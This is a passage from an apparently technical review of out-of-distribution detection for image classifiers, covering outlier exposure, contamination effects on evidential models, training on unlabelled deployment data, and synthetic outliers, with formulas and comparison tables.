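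A CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as its outlier set hardly improved. The reverse pairing, a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 outliers, worked best for Corbière. Both pairings have the same similarity in how the images were collected, so that similarity alone cannot be enough. Ten outlier classes are probably too few to mark the limits of a hundred ID classes.

Outliers also do not always have to resemble the ID data. Training with photographs from the web as outliers improved a house-number classifier's detection of emojis, although the baseline was already high. Corbière's poor result with SVHN is consistent with this, because a set of house numbers contains far fewer kinds of visual feature than a large collection of photographs.

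### How an outlier set can fail

An outlier set is too far from the ID data if a superficial difference is enough to tell the two apart. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ID images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier soon memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of OOD input. In their text experiments, detection improved significantly when they processed the outliers to look more like the ID text. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that with any outliers taken from a separate dataset, the detector may overfit to differences between the datasets that are unrelated to their content. The problem is worst for near OOD. *BootOOD* (2025) points out that even a carefully chosen outlier set may not match the fine distinctions this task requires.

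An outlier training set that is too narrow teaches the model to recognise one kind of outlier and little else. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that a CIFAR-100 classifier trained with outlier exposure has an AUROC of 99.99% on SVHN. Its mean AUROC across test sets, excluding SVHN, is only 78.9%, compared with 77.5% for a plain classifier. The exclusion suggests that SVHN was the outlier training set.

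Even fairly broad sets of outliers don't improve detection for every kind of unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment with a CIFAR-10 classifier and outliers from 597 classes of TinyImageNet photographs. Training on them improved detection for most test sets with unfamiliar content but not for MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so unlike natural photographs.

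Contamination is a different problem: some of the supposed outliers are in fact ID examples. The density ratio shows what this does to an ideal evidential model. Suppose that a fraction c of the outlier set consists of ordinary ID examples and that the genuine outliers have density q(x). The outlier density is then (1 − c) q(x) + c p_in(x), and the weight w(x), which sets S through S = K + νw, satisfies

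1 / w(x) = 1 + γc + γ(1 − c) q(x) / p_in(x)

For an ID input that never occurs among the genuine outliers, contamination lowers w from 1 to 1 / (1 + γc). With three classes, ν = 100 and γ = 1, a contamination of c = 5% lowers S on such an input from 103 to 98, and c = 20% lowers it to 86. With γ = 5, c = 20% lowers it to 53. But w still decreases as q(x) / p_in(x) increases, so the ideal model ranks all inputs in the same order as it would without contamination. Its AUROC stays the same, although a fixed threshold on S would reject more ID inputs.

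Uneven contamination does change the order. Suppose cats are one of ten equally common ID classes, and typical ID cats make up 5% of the outlier set. Cats are 10% of the ID data, so w = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.05) = 2/3 for a typical cat. With ν = 100 and γ = 1, S is 77 for typical cats and 110 for the other nine classes, and some OOD inputs will now have a higher S than a typical cat. The effect is strongest for rare kinds of ID input. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the ID data and 1% of the outliers gets w = 0.09 and S = 19, close to the minimum of 10.

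With outlier exposure, the ideal probability for a clear cat image falls to 0.70, compared with 0.88 for the mean of the ideal Dirichlet.

These calculations are for ideal networks, and real networks may tolerate some contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR image from 80 Million Tiny Images, but the remaining images presumably included other pictures of cats and trucks. Training with them still greatly improved outlier detection by their CIFAR-10 classifier.

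Choosing outliers close to the ID data can make it harder to avoid contamination. Unlabelled images from the same source as the ID data have few superficial differences for a network to exploit, but they are likely to include ID examples. *Predictive Sample Assignment* names two methods, UDG and ETOOD, that accept such a mixed pool and use clustering to pick out the ID examples. Clustering errors put ID images among the outliers or OOD images among the ID data.

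### Choosing, mixing and extending outliers

Several methods try to make better use of an existing outlier set. Outlier mining prioritizes outliers that the current model separates poorly from ID data. This moves p_out closer to the boundary of the ID data and covers more distant regions less. Hendrycks and colleagues saw this trade-off when they gave difficult outliers more weight, which improved detection of the hardest OOD inputs but made detection of noise slightly worse. Sampling for diversity counters the loss of coverage by drawing outliers from many parts of the pool.

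Mixing fills the space between the two datasets. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the formula of one such method, MixOE:

x_mix = λ x_in + (1 − λ) x_out

Here x_in is an ID image, x_out is an outlier and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The target label blends the true class and the uniform distribution in the same proportions as the two images. For an evidential model, the natural counterpart would be the target Dir(1 + νλ e_y), whose S falls from K + ν to K as the outlier's share grows.

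Another method, DivOE, extends the outlier set by applying adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that are computed from the model itself. (Some methods go further and generate outliers from scratch.)

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared these methods under one protocol. The ID data were CIFAR-10 with TinyImageNet as outliers, and ImageNet-1K with outliers from the larger ImageNet-21K. All the models were softmax classifiers, so the results may not carry over to evidential models. The table gives AUROCs averaged over several OOD test sets:

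| Method | Use of outliers | CIFAR-10 (%) | ImageNet-1K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | none | 90.6 | 76.7 |
| Outlier exposure | unchanged | 97.5 | 81.6 |
| POEM | mined near the boundary | 91.0 | 79.4 |
| MixOE | mixed with ID images | 97.5 | 78.9 |
| DivOE | extended by perturbation | 97.8 | 82.0 |
| RecOE | unchanged, with a new loss and score | 98.7 | 91.1 |

Most of the refinements made little difference or did harm. POEM's results are close to those of an energy-based loss with unselected outliers (90.9% and 79.9%), so mining may not be what limited its performance. On ImageNet-1K, some of the gain from outlier exposure probably comes from the additional training, which raised classification accuracy from 68.7% to 75.9%.

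RecOE, the method proposed by Shen, Fang and colleagues, gave the largest improvement. It finds a few directions that describe most of the variation in the network's features for ID data, does the same for outliers, and scores an input by which set of directions reconstructs its features better. On ImageNet-1K, it reached 90.6% with only the ID directions and 70.1% with only the outlier directions. Most of RecOE's advantage therefore seems to come from a better description of the ID data.

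The ranking of methods can also depend on the data. In another experiment, Shen, Fang and colleagues used 100 ImageNet-1K classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE's AUROC was 80.8%, below the 85.8% of plain outlier exposure. However, RecOE accepted fewer OOD inputs (63.6% against 69.2%) at the threshold that keeps 95% of ID inputs. Both the ID data and the outliers had changed, so it is unclear which caused the reversal.

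### Changing the labels of outliers

In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) keep the outliers as they are and change their target labels. The standard loss trains the model to give every class the same probability, even if the outlier is a school bus and one of the ID classes is "truck". Wan and colleagues argue that this erases useful information about similarity, so they replace the uniform target with a softened version of the model's prediction.

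The method softens a prediction by dividing all logits by a temperature T before the softmax. If the logits for truck, dog and cat are (4, 1, 0), the prediction is (0.94, 0.05, 0.02). With T = 4, the softened target is (0.54, 0.26, 0.20), which is much less confident but still gives truck the highest probability. The method learns T during training, between 1 and 10. One part of the loss pulls the softened target towards the uniform distribution, and the other pulls the model's prediction towards the softened target.

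Wan and colleagues also tested only softmax classifiers. A Dirichlet could keep the same information while keeping S low. For example, the outlier target (1.63, 0.77, 0.60) has the softened prediction as its mean and an S of 3, the same as the flat target.

Their experiments used TinyImageNet images from 597 classes as outliers for CIFAR. For ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 classes from ImageNet-1K, the outliers were the other 800 classes. The AUROCs were:

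| ID data | OOD test | No outliers (%) | Outlier exposure (%) | MixOE (%) | New labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 88.0 | 94.8 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.7 | 96.0 | 91.9 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 80.3 | 88.3 | 81.0 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 77.8 | 81.4 | 76.4 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 83.3 | 84.5 | 82.6 | 85.6 |
| ImageNet-200 | far | 90.1 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 89.2 |

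The new labels gave the largest gain on far OOD for CIFAR-100. A fixed temperature of 4.5 achieved most of this gain (85.5%), but with a standard deviation between runs of 3.9 points instead of 0.4.

The near-OOD gains for CIFAR might be smaller on OOD inputs from an unknown source. One of the near-OOD test sets is TinyImageNet, and the outliers are TinyImageNet images from other classes, so a model could do well partly by recognising how these images were prepared.

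On far OOD for ImageNet-200, every outlier-trained model in the table had a lower AUROC than the classifier that used no outliers. The 800 outlier classes were varied but came from the same source as the ID data, while the far test sets included textures and photographs of plants and animals from other collections. Training on these outliers improved detection of unfamiliar ImageNet classes but slightly worsened detection of the far OOD images.

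## What else does training on outliers cost, and when are there none to be had?

Researchers who work with small photographs can usually use another collection of photographs as outliers, but many other fields have no suitable collection. Even where one exists, training on it can make the classifier less accurate or interfere with parts of the network not involved in detection.

### Fields without a ready outlier set

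A chest X-ray of a child is OOD for a model trained on X-rays of adults. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and lists seven ways in which a medical image can differ from the training data. The image may come from a different kind of scanner, show another part of the body or a different view of it, be blurred, follow another hospital's procedures, contain an unknown disease, or belong to a patient from an unfamiliar group. Scans of the wrong body part are easy to collect but probably as uninformative as house numbers were for CIFAR-10. Images of a disease so rare that the training set lacks it would be more useful, but a hospital is unlikely to have many.

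It is also unclear which images should count as outliers. Hong and colleagues argue that a change matters only if it affects something relevant to the task. For example, an object classifier should accept a familiar object against a new background, but a scene classifier should not. Someone building an X-ray model therefore has to decide whether images from another hospital are outliers or slightly unusual ID data. According to Hong and colleagues, medical researchers widely use uncertainty scores to find OOD images. They also report that most single-pass methods for computing these scores, including evidential deep learning, learn them from ID data alone.

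*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* names autonomous driving as a case where OOD inputs are certain to occur but differ every time, so nobody can select representative examples in advance. An experiment in the paper shows why the choice of examples matters. A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra class for everything else. It then detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes. The paper also cites a detector by Jung and colleagues (2021) for unexpected road obstacles. Its score is the network's largest logit, which can be computed without outliers.

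With sensor data, another dataset may also not fit the model at all. The Sensorless Drive data describe the condition of an electric motor with 49 features derived from its current, and an outlier would be a defect that nobody has recorded. Readings from a different machine would probably not have the same features, and producing new defects means damaging motors. Charpentier and colleagues used uniform noise as the outliers instead, with the poor results described above.

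Even a standard outlier set can become unavailable. The strongest early results for outlier exposure on small images relied on 80 Million Tiny Images, which MIT withdrew in 2020 after Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that it contained racist and misogynistic labels. Its creators asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies, because it was too large and its images too small to check by hand. Many later experiments use downsized ImageNet photographs instead, a much smaller and less varied source.

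### Lower accuracy on shifted inputs

Outlier exposure can make a network uncertain about inputs it would otherwise classify correctly, because it trains the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images. This matters because a classifier should often keep working when its inputs change slightly. An X-ray model, for example, is more useful if it can classify images from a second hospital than if it rejects them all.

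*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested this with two versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, both trained on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally and the other with outlier exposure to TIN-597, a set of ImageNet photographs from 597 classes in TinyImageNet's small format. The test images belonged to the CIFAR-10 classes but looked different from the training images. Some were CIFAR-10 images with one of 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, and others came from the STL-10 and CINIC-10 collections. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than 10%. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and did not improve detection of MNIST digits.

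An ideal network would not lose accuracy in this way. Its output under outlier exposure would be w(x) η(x) + [1 − w(x)] / K, and adding the same amount to every class leaves the most probable class unchanged, but its lead shrinks. With ten classes and w = 0.1, an image that clearly shows a truck gets a probability of 0.19 for "truck" and 0.09 for each other class, so a fairly small error in the network's estimate can change the prediction. This probably explains at least part of the loss. An ideal Prior Network with ν = 100 would still give "truck" 0.55 and the others 0.05 each, so evidential models may lose less accuracy, but the experiment included only softmax classifiers.

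The choice of outliers may have made the result look worse. The outliers come from ImageNet, as do the STL-10 images and most of those in CINIC-10. A network that learned to recognise outliers partly by how ImageNet photographs look at low resolution would also be uncertain about these test images, even when they show a familiar object. But this cannot explain a worse result on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

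Some outlier-trained models lose no accuracy on ID data. Malinin and Gales's reverse Prior Network, for example, made slightly fewer errors on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary classifier. A developer who trains on outliers should therefore measure accuracy on shifted inputs separately, because neither AUROC nor ordinary test accuracy will reveal a loss there.

### Interference from batch normalisation

Published results for Prior Networks disagree widely, and Shen and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to batch normalisation (BatchNorm). They trained reverse Prior Networks on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the outliers. They used two common image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet, each with and without BatchNorm layers. Removing the layers improved detection on four OOD test sets.

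BatchNorm keeps the values inside a network within a convenient range, which makes deep networks easier to train. During training, it takes each feature h and computes

h′ = a (h − μ) / σ + b

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the current batch of examples, and a and b are learned. In use, the network may receive only one image at a time, so it replaces μ and σ with running averages from training. An ordinary classifier's batches all come from the ID data, so the two sets of values are similar. Outliers can break this similarity.

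Shen and colleagues do not explain how BatchNorm harms detection, so this explanation is conjecture. Suppose that a feature has a mean of 0 on ID images and 4 on outliers, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Suppose also that the training code passes ID images and outliers through the network in separate batches of equal size. BatchNorm then subtracts 0 from the ID images and 4 from the outliers, so both groups have a mean of 0 and the later layers cannot use the difference in means to tell them apart. The running averages settle at a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. BatchNorm uses these averages after training, so a typical ID image then gets −2 (before a and b apply) instead of the 0 it got during training.

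If each batch instead contains equal numbers of ID images and outliers, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is √5 ≈ 2.24. ID images then get about −0.89 and outliers about +0.89, both in training and in use. This is much better, but an ID image's value now depends on which outliers the developer chose and varies somewhat with the outliers in its batch.

The ablation does not test either explanation, because removing BatchNorm also changes how the whole network trains. A better test would keep the BatchNorm layers but calculate their statistics from ID images alone. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, uses only each example's own values, so it should avoid this mixing.

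### Class information in S

Training on outliers also seems to remove information about the class from S, though this is hardly a cost. Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, trained several kinds of evidential model and then tried to guess the true class of each test example from S alone. They used three simple classifiers for this, among them a decision tree. The table gives the best average accuracy over 50 runs, on film reviews from IMDB (positive or negative) and on MNIST digits:

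| Model | Outliers in training | IMDB (%) | MNIST (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidential method | none | 94.3 | 37.9 |
| EDL-GEN | manufactured | not tested | 14.7 |
| Prior Network | book reviews; handwritten letters | 55.0 | 15.2 |
| Guessing | – | 50 | 10 |

For film reviews, S from the original method predicted the class about as accurately as the model itself, which was right 94.0% of the time. S had nearly collapsed to one value for each class. On newsgroup posts with 20 topics, S alone still gave 76.2% accuracy, compared with 80.1% for the full model.

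Davies and colleagues attribute this to classification errors. The original method's loss penalises evidence for wrong classes, and they suggest that this reduces evidence most in the classes the model often confuses. In 90 small networks trained on MNIST, the correlation between the share of a class that the model recognised and its uncertainty about that class was −0.998. It was −0.49 for EDL-GEN and −0.40 for Prior Networks.

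In an ideal model S does not depend on the class, since S = K + νw for clear and ambiguous inputs of every class. A strong dependence is therefore a fault. For example, if negative reviews generally get a lower S than positive ones, a single threshold will reject more of the negative reviews. The Prior Network loses nothing useful when S does not depend on the class, because the proportions of α still contain the class prediction.

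The experiment does not show that the outliers cause the difference. A Prior Network's loss also sets the same target for S in every ID class, while the original method's penalty ignores evidence for the correct class and so lets S settle at different levels. Training a Prior Network with γ = 0, which keeps the ID target but removes the outliers, would separate the two explanations. The EDL-GEN result gives some support to the outlier explanation, because that method has no common target for S, but it covers only MNIST. Davies and colleagues also did not measure OOD detection in this experiment, so their results don't show that a model with less class information in S is a better detector.

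### Learning from the inputs met in use

The best answer to a shortage of outliers is to collect them from the inputs a classifier receives once deployed. Most of these inputs are presumably ID and some are OOD, and storing them costs little. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, proposed training on such inputs without labelling them. They argue that these inputs match future OOD inputs better than a dataset collected elsewhere would, and that developers don't have to remove ID examples from the outlier set.

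Their model of the stream is a mixture:

p_wild(x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)

Here π is the unknown share of OOD inputs. The formula assumes that the ID part of the stream follows the same distribution as the labelled training data.

One could use the whole stream as the outlier set for a Prior Network, which makes c = 1 − π in the earlier contamination formula. With ten classes, ν = 100, γ = 1 and π = 10%, an ideal network would give S ≈ 63 to a clearly ID input and S = 10 to an input that never occurs in the ID data, so it would still rank these two correctly. But an input ten times as common among OOD inputs as among ID inputs would get S ≈ 44, which is not far below the ID value, and a real network's errors could easily hide the difference.

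WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, uses the labelled ID data to compensate for the contamination. It trains a detector to accept as few inputs from the stream as possible, on two conditions: the detector must reject at most a small share of the labelled ID data, and the classifier must stay about as accurate as before. Let e_in be the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects and e_out the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. The share of the stream that it accepts is

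(1 − π)(1 − e_in) + π e_out

With π = 10% and a limit of 5% on e_in, the first term cannot fall below 85.5%. Once the detector reaches the limit, it can accept less of the stream only by accepting fewer OOD inputs. Lowering e_out from 20% to 5%, for example, reduces the accepted share from 87.5% to 86%.

To make this trainable, WOODS replaces the error counts with smooth losses and adds a penalty for breaking each condition. It starts from a trained classifier, checks the conditions after every pass through the data, and increases the penalty for any that fail. The condition on accuracy guards against part of the damage found with outlier exposure, but it covers only ID data, not shifted inputs.

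Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, instead try to pick the OOD inputs out of the stream before training the detector. Their method, SAL, first trains a classifier on the labelled data. For each input in the stream, it treats the predicted class as the true label and computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the network's weights would have to change to fit that label better. It subtracts the average gradient of the ID training data and finds the single direction v along which the results vary most. The score of an input is

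τ = ⟨gradient − average ID gradient, v⟩²

ID inputs should have gradients close to the average, so most of the variation should come from OOD inputs. SAL sets a threshold so that, for example, 95% of the labelled ID examples fall below it. Inputs from the stream that fall above it become candidate outliers, and SAL trains a binary detector to separate them from the labelled ID data.

### How well this works

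Both papers measure detection by FPR95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts as ID when its threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, WOODS lowered FPR95 by 48.1 percentage points on average compared with a strong method that uses no outliers, and by 7.4 points compared with outlier exposure. Du and colleagues report an FPR95 of 1.9% for SAL and 7.8% for WOODS.

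These figures come from favourable conditions. Du and colleagues simulated the stream by mixing ID images with 10% of images from an OOD dataset, then tested on images from the same OOD dataset. This shows that a detector can learn from unlabelled examples of one kind of OOD input, but it is much weaker evidence of how the detector would respond to a new kind. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also ran tests in which the OOD inputs in training and testing differed, which is more realistic for a system whose environment keeps changing.

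A low share of OOD inputs makes the task harder for both methods. If π is 0.1%, lowering e_out from 20% to 5% changes the detector's decision on only 15 of every 100,000 inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a guarantee for WOODS with an error term proportional to 1/π. The rest of that term shrinks at best in inverse proportion to about the square root of the amount of data, so a tenfold drop in π requires roughly a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee. The proof covers two classes and assumes a limit on how flexible the network can be. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks can exceed such limits, but conjecture that their training procedure restrains the network enough.

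When π is low, a large share of SAL's candidates are ID inputs. Suppose the stream has 10,000 inputs, and the filter catches every OOD input but also wrongly selects 5% of the ID inputs. With π = 10%, the candidates are 1,000 OOD inputs and 450 ID inputs, so 31% of them are ID. With π = 1%, 83% are. The ID inputs that the filter selects tend to be those that the classifier finds difficult. If an ideal Prior Network with ten classes and ν = 100 used the candidates from π = 10% as outliers, it would give these difficult ID inputs S ≈ 24, compared with 110 for other ID inputs.

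The filter can also miss OOD inputs. When a classifier gives its predicted class a probability close to one, the gradient for that class is close to zero, whether or not the input is familiar. A network trained to separate cars from trucks may classify a dog as a truck with high confidence, and SAL would probably leave the dog out of the candidates. The theory behind SAL doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the gradients of the stream and the ID data differ sufficiently.

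More recent methods keep the same mixture assumption but find the outliers differently. *LoD* (2025) deliberately gives the unlabelled inputs noisy labels and uses differences in loss to find the outliers, while *Medix* (2025) uses robust statistics of the gradients. Neither WOODS nor SAL is an evidential model, but the candidate outliers selected by a filter could serve as the outlier set for one.

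A better filter cannot correct a wrong assumption about the ID data. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine, all its new images may differ slightly from the training set, including those the classifier classifies correctly. Under the mixture formula, these images count as OOD, and a detector trained on the stream may learn to reject nearly everything from the new machine. To avoid this, someone has to identify fresh ID examples from the hospital.

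The model also has to receive OOD inputs before it can learn from them. An X-ray model for adults would have to process children's X-rays for some time without a suitable detector, and a driving system would have to encounter enough strange objects on the road. Developers who need protection from the first day can use this approach only if they can collect the data in a trial where errors do no harm.

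## Can outliers be manufactured from the training data?

A developer without OOD examples can try to make some by altering the training data, aiming to place them just outside the ID data so that the model learns a tight boundary. Some methods make whole images, while others make points in a network's feature space (the space of outputs from one of its last layers). Of the methods below, only the generative evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution. The others train ordinary classifiers or object detectors.

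### How close should an outlier be?

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, show the benefit of nearby outliers with a two-dimensional example. Two classes, each a Gaussian cloud, lie inside a square with sides of 100 units. A small network learned to separate the classes and to give both the same probability on 100 outliers. When the outliers came from the whole square, the network stayed overconfident near the two clouds. When they came from a central square with sides of 40, it was confident only on the clouds and uncertain everywhere else, including the outer parts where it had seen no outliers.

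Most of the distant outliers are wasted. The central square covers 16% of the large one, so only about 16 of 100 evenly spread outliers fall where they are needed. Adding more outliers can make up for this in the plane, but in ten dimensions the share drops to 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000. Nearby outliers avoid this waste, although the network still has to extrapolate from them to regions further out.

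Outliers that are too close overlap with the ID data and act like contamination. Suppose a feature follows a standard normal distribution on ID data, and someone makes outliers by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With three classes, ν = 100 and γ = 1, an ideal reverse Prior Network would give S ≈ 56 to the most typical input and S ≈ 34 to an input three standard deviations away. The typical input still gets the higher S, but its S has fallen by almost half, and a real network's errors could easily hide the remaining difference. Accuracy can suffer too, because the loss trains the network to be undecided about inputs that it should classify.

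### Training a generator with the classifier

Lee and colleagues make their outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator G, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is real. Normally G learns to make images that D cannot tell from training images, and these would be useless as outliers. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second goal for G, which is to make images that leave the classifier undecided. The joint objective is

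E_in[−ln p_y(x)] + β E_G[KL(U ‖ p(x))] + E_in[ln D(x)] + E_G[ln(1 − D(x))]

Here E_G is the average over generated images, U is the uniform distribution over classes and p(x) is the classifier's prediction. The classifier and the generator minimise the objective, while the discriminator maximises it. Training updates the discriminator, the generator and the classifier in turn. For the classifier, this is outlier exposure with generated images, where β replaces γ.

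The β term pushes generated images away from the classes, and the last term pulls them back towards real images. As *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019) notes, β controls how close the outliers lie to the edge of the ID data.

Using the classifier's own uncertainty as a guide can fail where outliers are most needed. If the classifier is wrongly confident in some region outside the ID data, the β term steers the generator away from that region. With two classes, an ambiguous ID image can also satisfy both of the generator's objectives. When Lee and colleagues trained their generator on MNIST, some of its images still looked like new digits.

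They tested the method with a 13-layer VGG network, using maximum probability as the score. For comparison, they also trained on real outliers, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers for SVHN and the reverse. The AUROCs were:

| ID data | OOD test | No outliers (%) | Real outliers (%) | Generated outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 64.6 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SVHN | LSUN | 61.8 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
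| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 39.6 | 31.8 | 72.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 40.7 | 34.8 | 75.1 |

Generated outliers clearly beat a badly chosen real set on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on in-distribution images did not fall. But the CIFAR-10 classifier trained without outliers scored below chance at detecting them, so it is a very weak baseline. Malinin and Gales's plain softmax classifier reached 88.7% against TinyImageNet, well above even the result with generated outliers.

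The gain disappeared on better classifiers. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared several detection methods on CIFAR-10 with two modern networks, averaging over six OOD test sets. Generated outliers gave an AUROC of 89.6% with WideResNet and 54.1% with DenseNet. Maximum probability, which used no outliers, gave 90.9% and 92.5%.

The generator can also produce many similar images, which leaves parts of the boundary uncovered. When Lee and colleagues penalized similarity between generated images, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet rose from 72.0% to 78.4%. They considered the gains relatively marginal for the added complexity and left the penalty optional.

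Lee and colleagues also still needed OOD examples to tune the method. They used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate. Someone with no OOD examples would have to choose these settings another way, and might get worse results.

Later work went beyond detection. *UQGAN* (Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann, 2022) used a GAN to train a classifier that estimates both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

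### The generative evidential network

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) makes outliers by altering individual training images instead of starting from random numbers. Each image gets its own altered copy, so the outliers cannot all collapse into a few similar pictures. Davies and colleagues call this method EDL-GEN, and its S revealed little about the class of an input.

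The method relies on a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. For MNIST the code z has 50 numbers. Images with similar codes tend to have similar content, so a small change to the code should give a related image. Training repeats these steps:

1. The encoder turns a training image x into a code z.
2. A small network G computes how much noise to add to each number in the code, and the method draws noise ε of that size.
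3. The decoder turns z + ε into an image x̄, which becomes the outlier.
4. One discriminator, D′, learns to tell altered codes from original ones, and another, D, learns to tell the decoded images from real ones.

G learns to maximise ln D′(z + ε) + ln(1 − D(x̄)). The aim is for D′ to classify the altered code z + ε as real and for D to distinguish the image x̄ from real images. Developers therefore don't have to set the noise level by hand.

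The classifier has one output f_k(x) per class. Each output acts as a binary classifier that separates its class from the outliers, with the loss

L₁ = −Σ_k { E_k[ln σ(f_k(x))] + E_out[ln(1 − σ(f_k(x)))] }

where E_k is the average over examples of class k and σ(f) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f)). The evidence for class k is exp(f_k), so α_k = 1 + exp(f_k). A second term discourages evidence for wrong classes:

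L₂ = (1 − m_y) KL[Dir(α₋y) ‖ Dir(1)]

Here α₋y contains the concentration parameters of all classes except the true one, and m_y is the predicted probability of the true class. The full loss is L₁ + E_in[L₂]. The weight 1 − m_y makes the penalty small when the model assigns the true class a high probability.

With equal numbers of outliers and examples of each class, the ideal solution of L₁ is exp(f_k) = p_k(x) / p_out(x), where p_k is the density of class k. This gives vacuity an unusually clear meaning. If all classes are equally common, p_in is the average of the class densities, so

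S = K [1 + p_in(x) / p_out(x)]

K / S = p_out(x) / [p_in(x) + p_out(x)]

If outliers and ID inputs are equally common, vacuity is then the probability that x is an outlier. Where the two densities are equal, an input that clearly belongs to the first of three classes gets α = (4, 1, 1), so S = 6 and vacuity is 0.5. The reverse Prior Network with ν = 100 had a vacuity of only 0.06 at the same point. There is no target strength ν to choose, and S can grow without limit where outliers are very rare. L₂ and imperfect training will shift the values somewhat. The probability also refers only to the manufactured outliers, not to the unfamiliar inputs the model receives in use.

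Sensoy and colleagues tested detection by training a LeNet on five classes and using the other five as OOD inputs. The AUROC on MNIST was 96.5%, nearly the same as the 96.6% for Lee and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10 it was 77.5%, the highest of the detectors they compared. In separate tests, their method was as accurate as the original evidential method, at 99.3% on MNIST and 83% on five CIFAR-10 classes.

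Sensoy and colleagues used predictive entropy as their score, which does not account for S, so the detection results do not show whether S or vacuity works as the formula suggests. They also acknowledge that misclassified in-distribution images get high entropy.

The autoencoder may introduce a further problem because its reconstructions are usually blurry, especially for photographs. D can then recognise decoded images by their blur even if G adds almost no noise. In that case the outliers would be blurred copies of ID images, and the classifier could learn to treat blur as the sign of an unfamiliar input. Training with reconstructions without G's noise as the outliers would show how much of the gain comes from blur.

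A forward pass takes no more computation than with any other evidential classifier, but training also involves an encoder, a decoder, the network G and two discriminators.

### Sampling from feature space

VOS (virtual outlier synthesis) makes outliers in the space of the network's last hidden layer rather than as images. This avoids training a generator, and *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) gives having fewer dimensions as the main reason for working in that space.

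Let h(x) be the features of a training example x. VOS fits one Gaussian per class, with a separate mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix:

μ_k = (1/N_k) Σ_{i: y_i = k} h(x_i)

Σ = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_{i: y_i = k} [h(x_i) − μ_k][h(x_i) − μ_k]ᵀ

N_k is the number of examples in class k and N is the total. VOS then draws points v from each Gaussian and keeps those whose density is below a threshold ε. In experiments with object detectors, Du and colleagues drew 10,000 points per class and kept only the least likely one. They updated the Gaussians throughout training, using the features of 1,000 recent examples per class.

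The distance of the least likely point from the class mean depends on the number of dimensions. In two dimensions, the least likely of 10,000 points is about 4.3 standard deviations from the mean, clearly outside the cloud. In 512 dimensions, even a typical point is about 22.6 standard deviations away, because small deviations in many directions add up. The least likely of 10,000 is at about 25.3, only 12% further out. VOS therefore makes outliers very close to the ID data when the feature space has many dimensions.

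The network's last layer turns each v into logits, from which VOS computes the free energy E. A small extra network φ converts the energy into an estimated probability g = σ(−φ(E)) that the input is ID. The additional loss is

E_in[−ln g(x)] + E_v[−ln(1 − g(v))]

Because the energy corresponds to −ln S, the same loss could train an evidential model directly, but Du and colleagues did not test a Dirichlet output.

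Their main experiments concern object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. They trained a detector on PASCAL VOC, which has 20 classes of everyday objects, and took OOD objects from the MS-COCO photograph collection. The table compares several kinds of outlier. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the detector finds and labels ID objects:

| Outliers in training | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
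|---|---|---|
| None, energy as the score | 83.7 | 48.7 |
| Images from a GAN | 83.7 | 48.5 |
| Mixtures of ID objects | 61.2 | 44.3 |
| ID features with added noise | 68.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian noise as features | 86.0 | 48.5 |
| VOS | 88.7 | 48.9 |
| Real photographs, outlier exposure | 90.2 | not reported |

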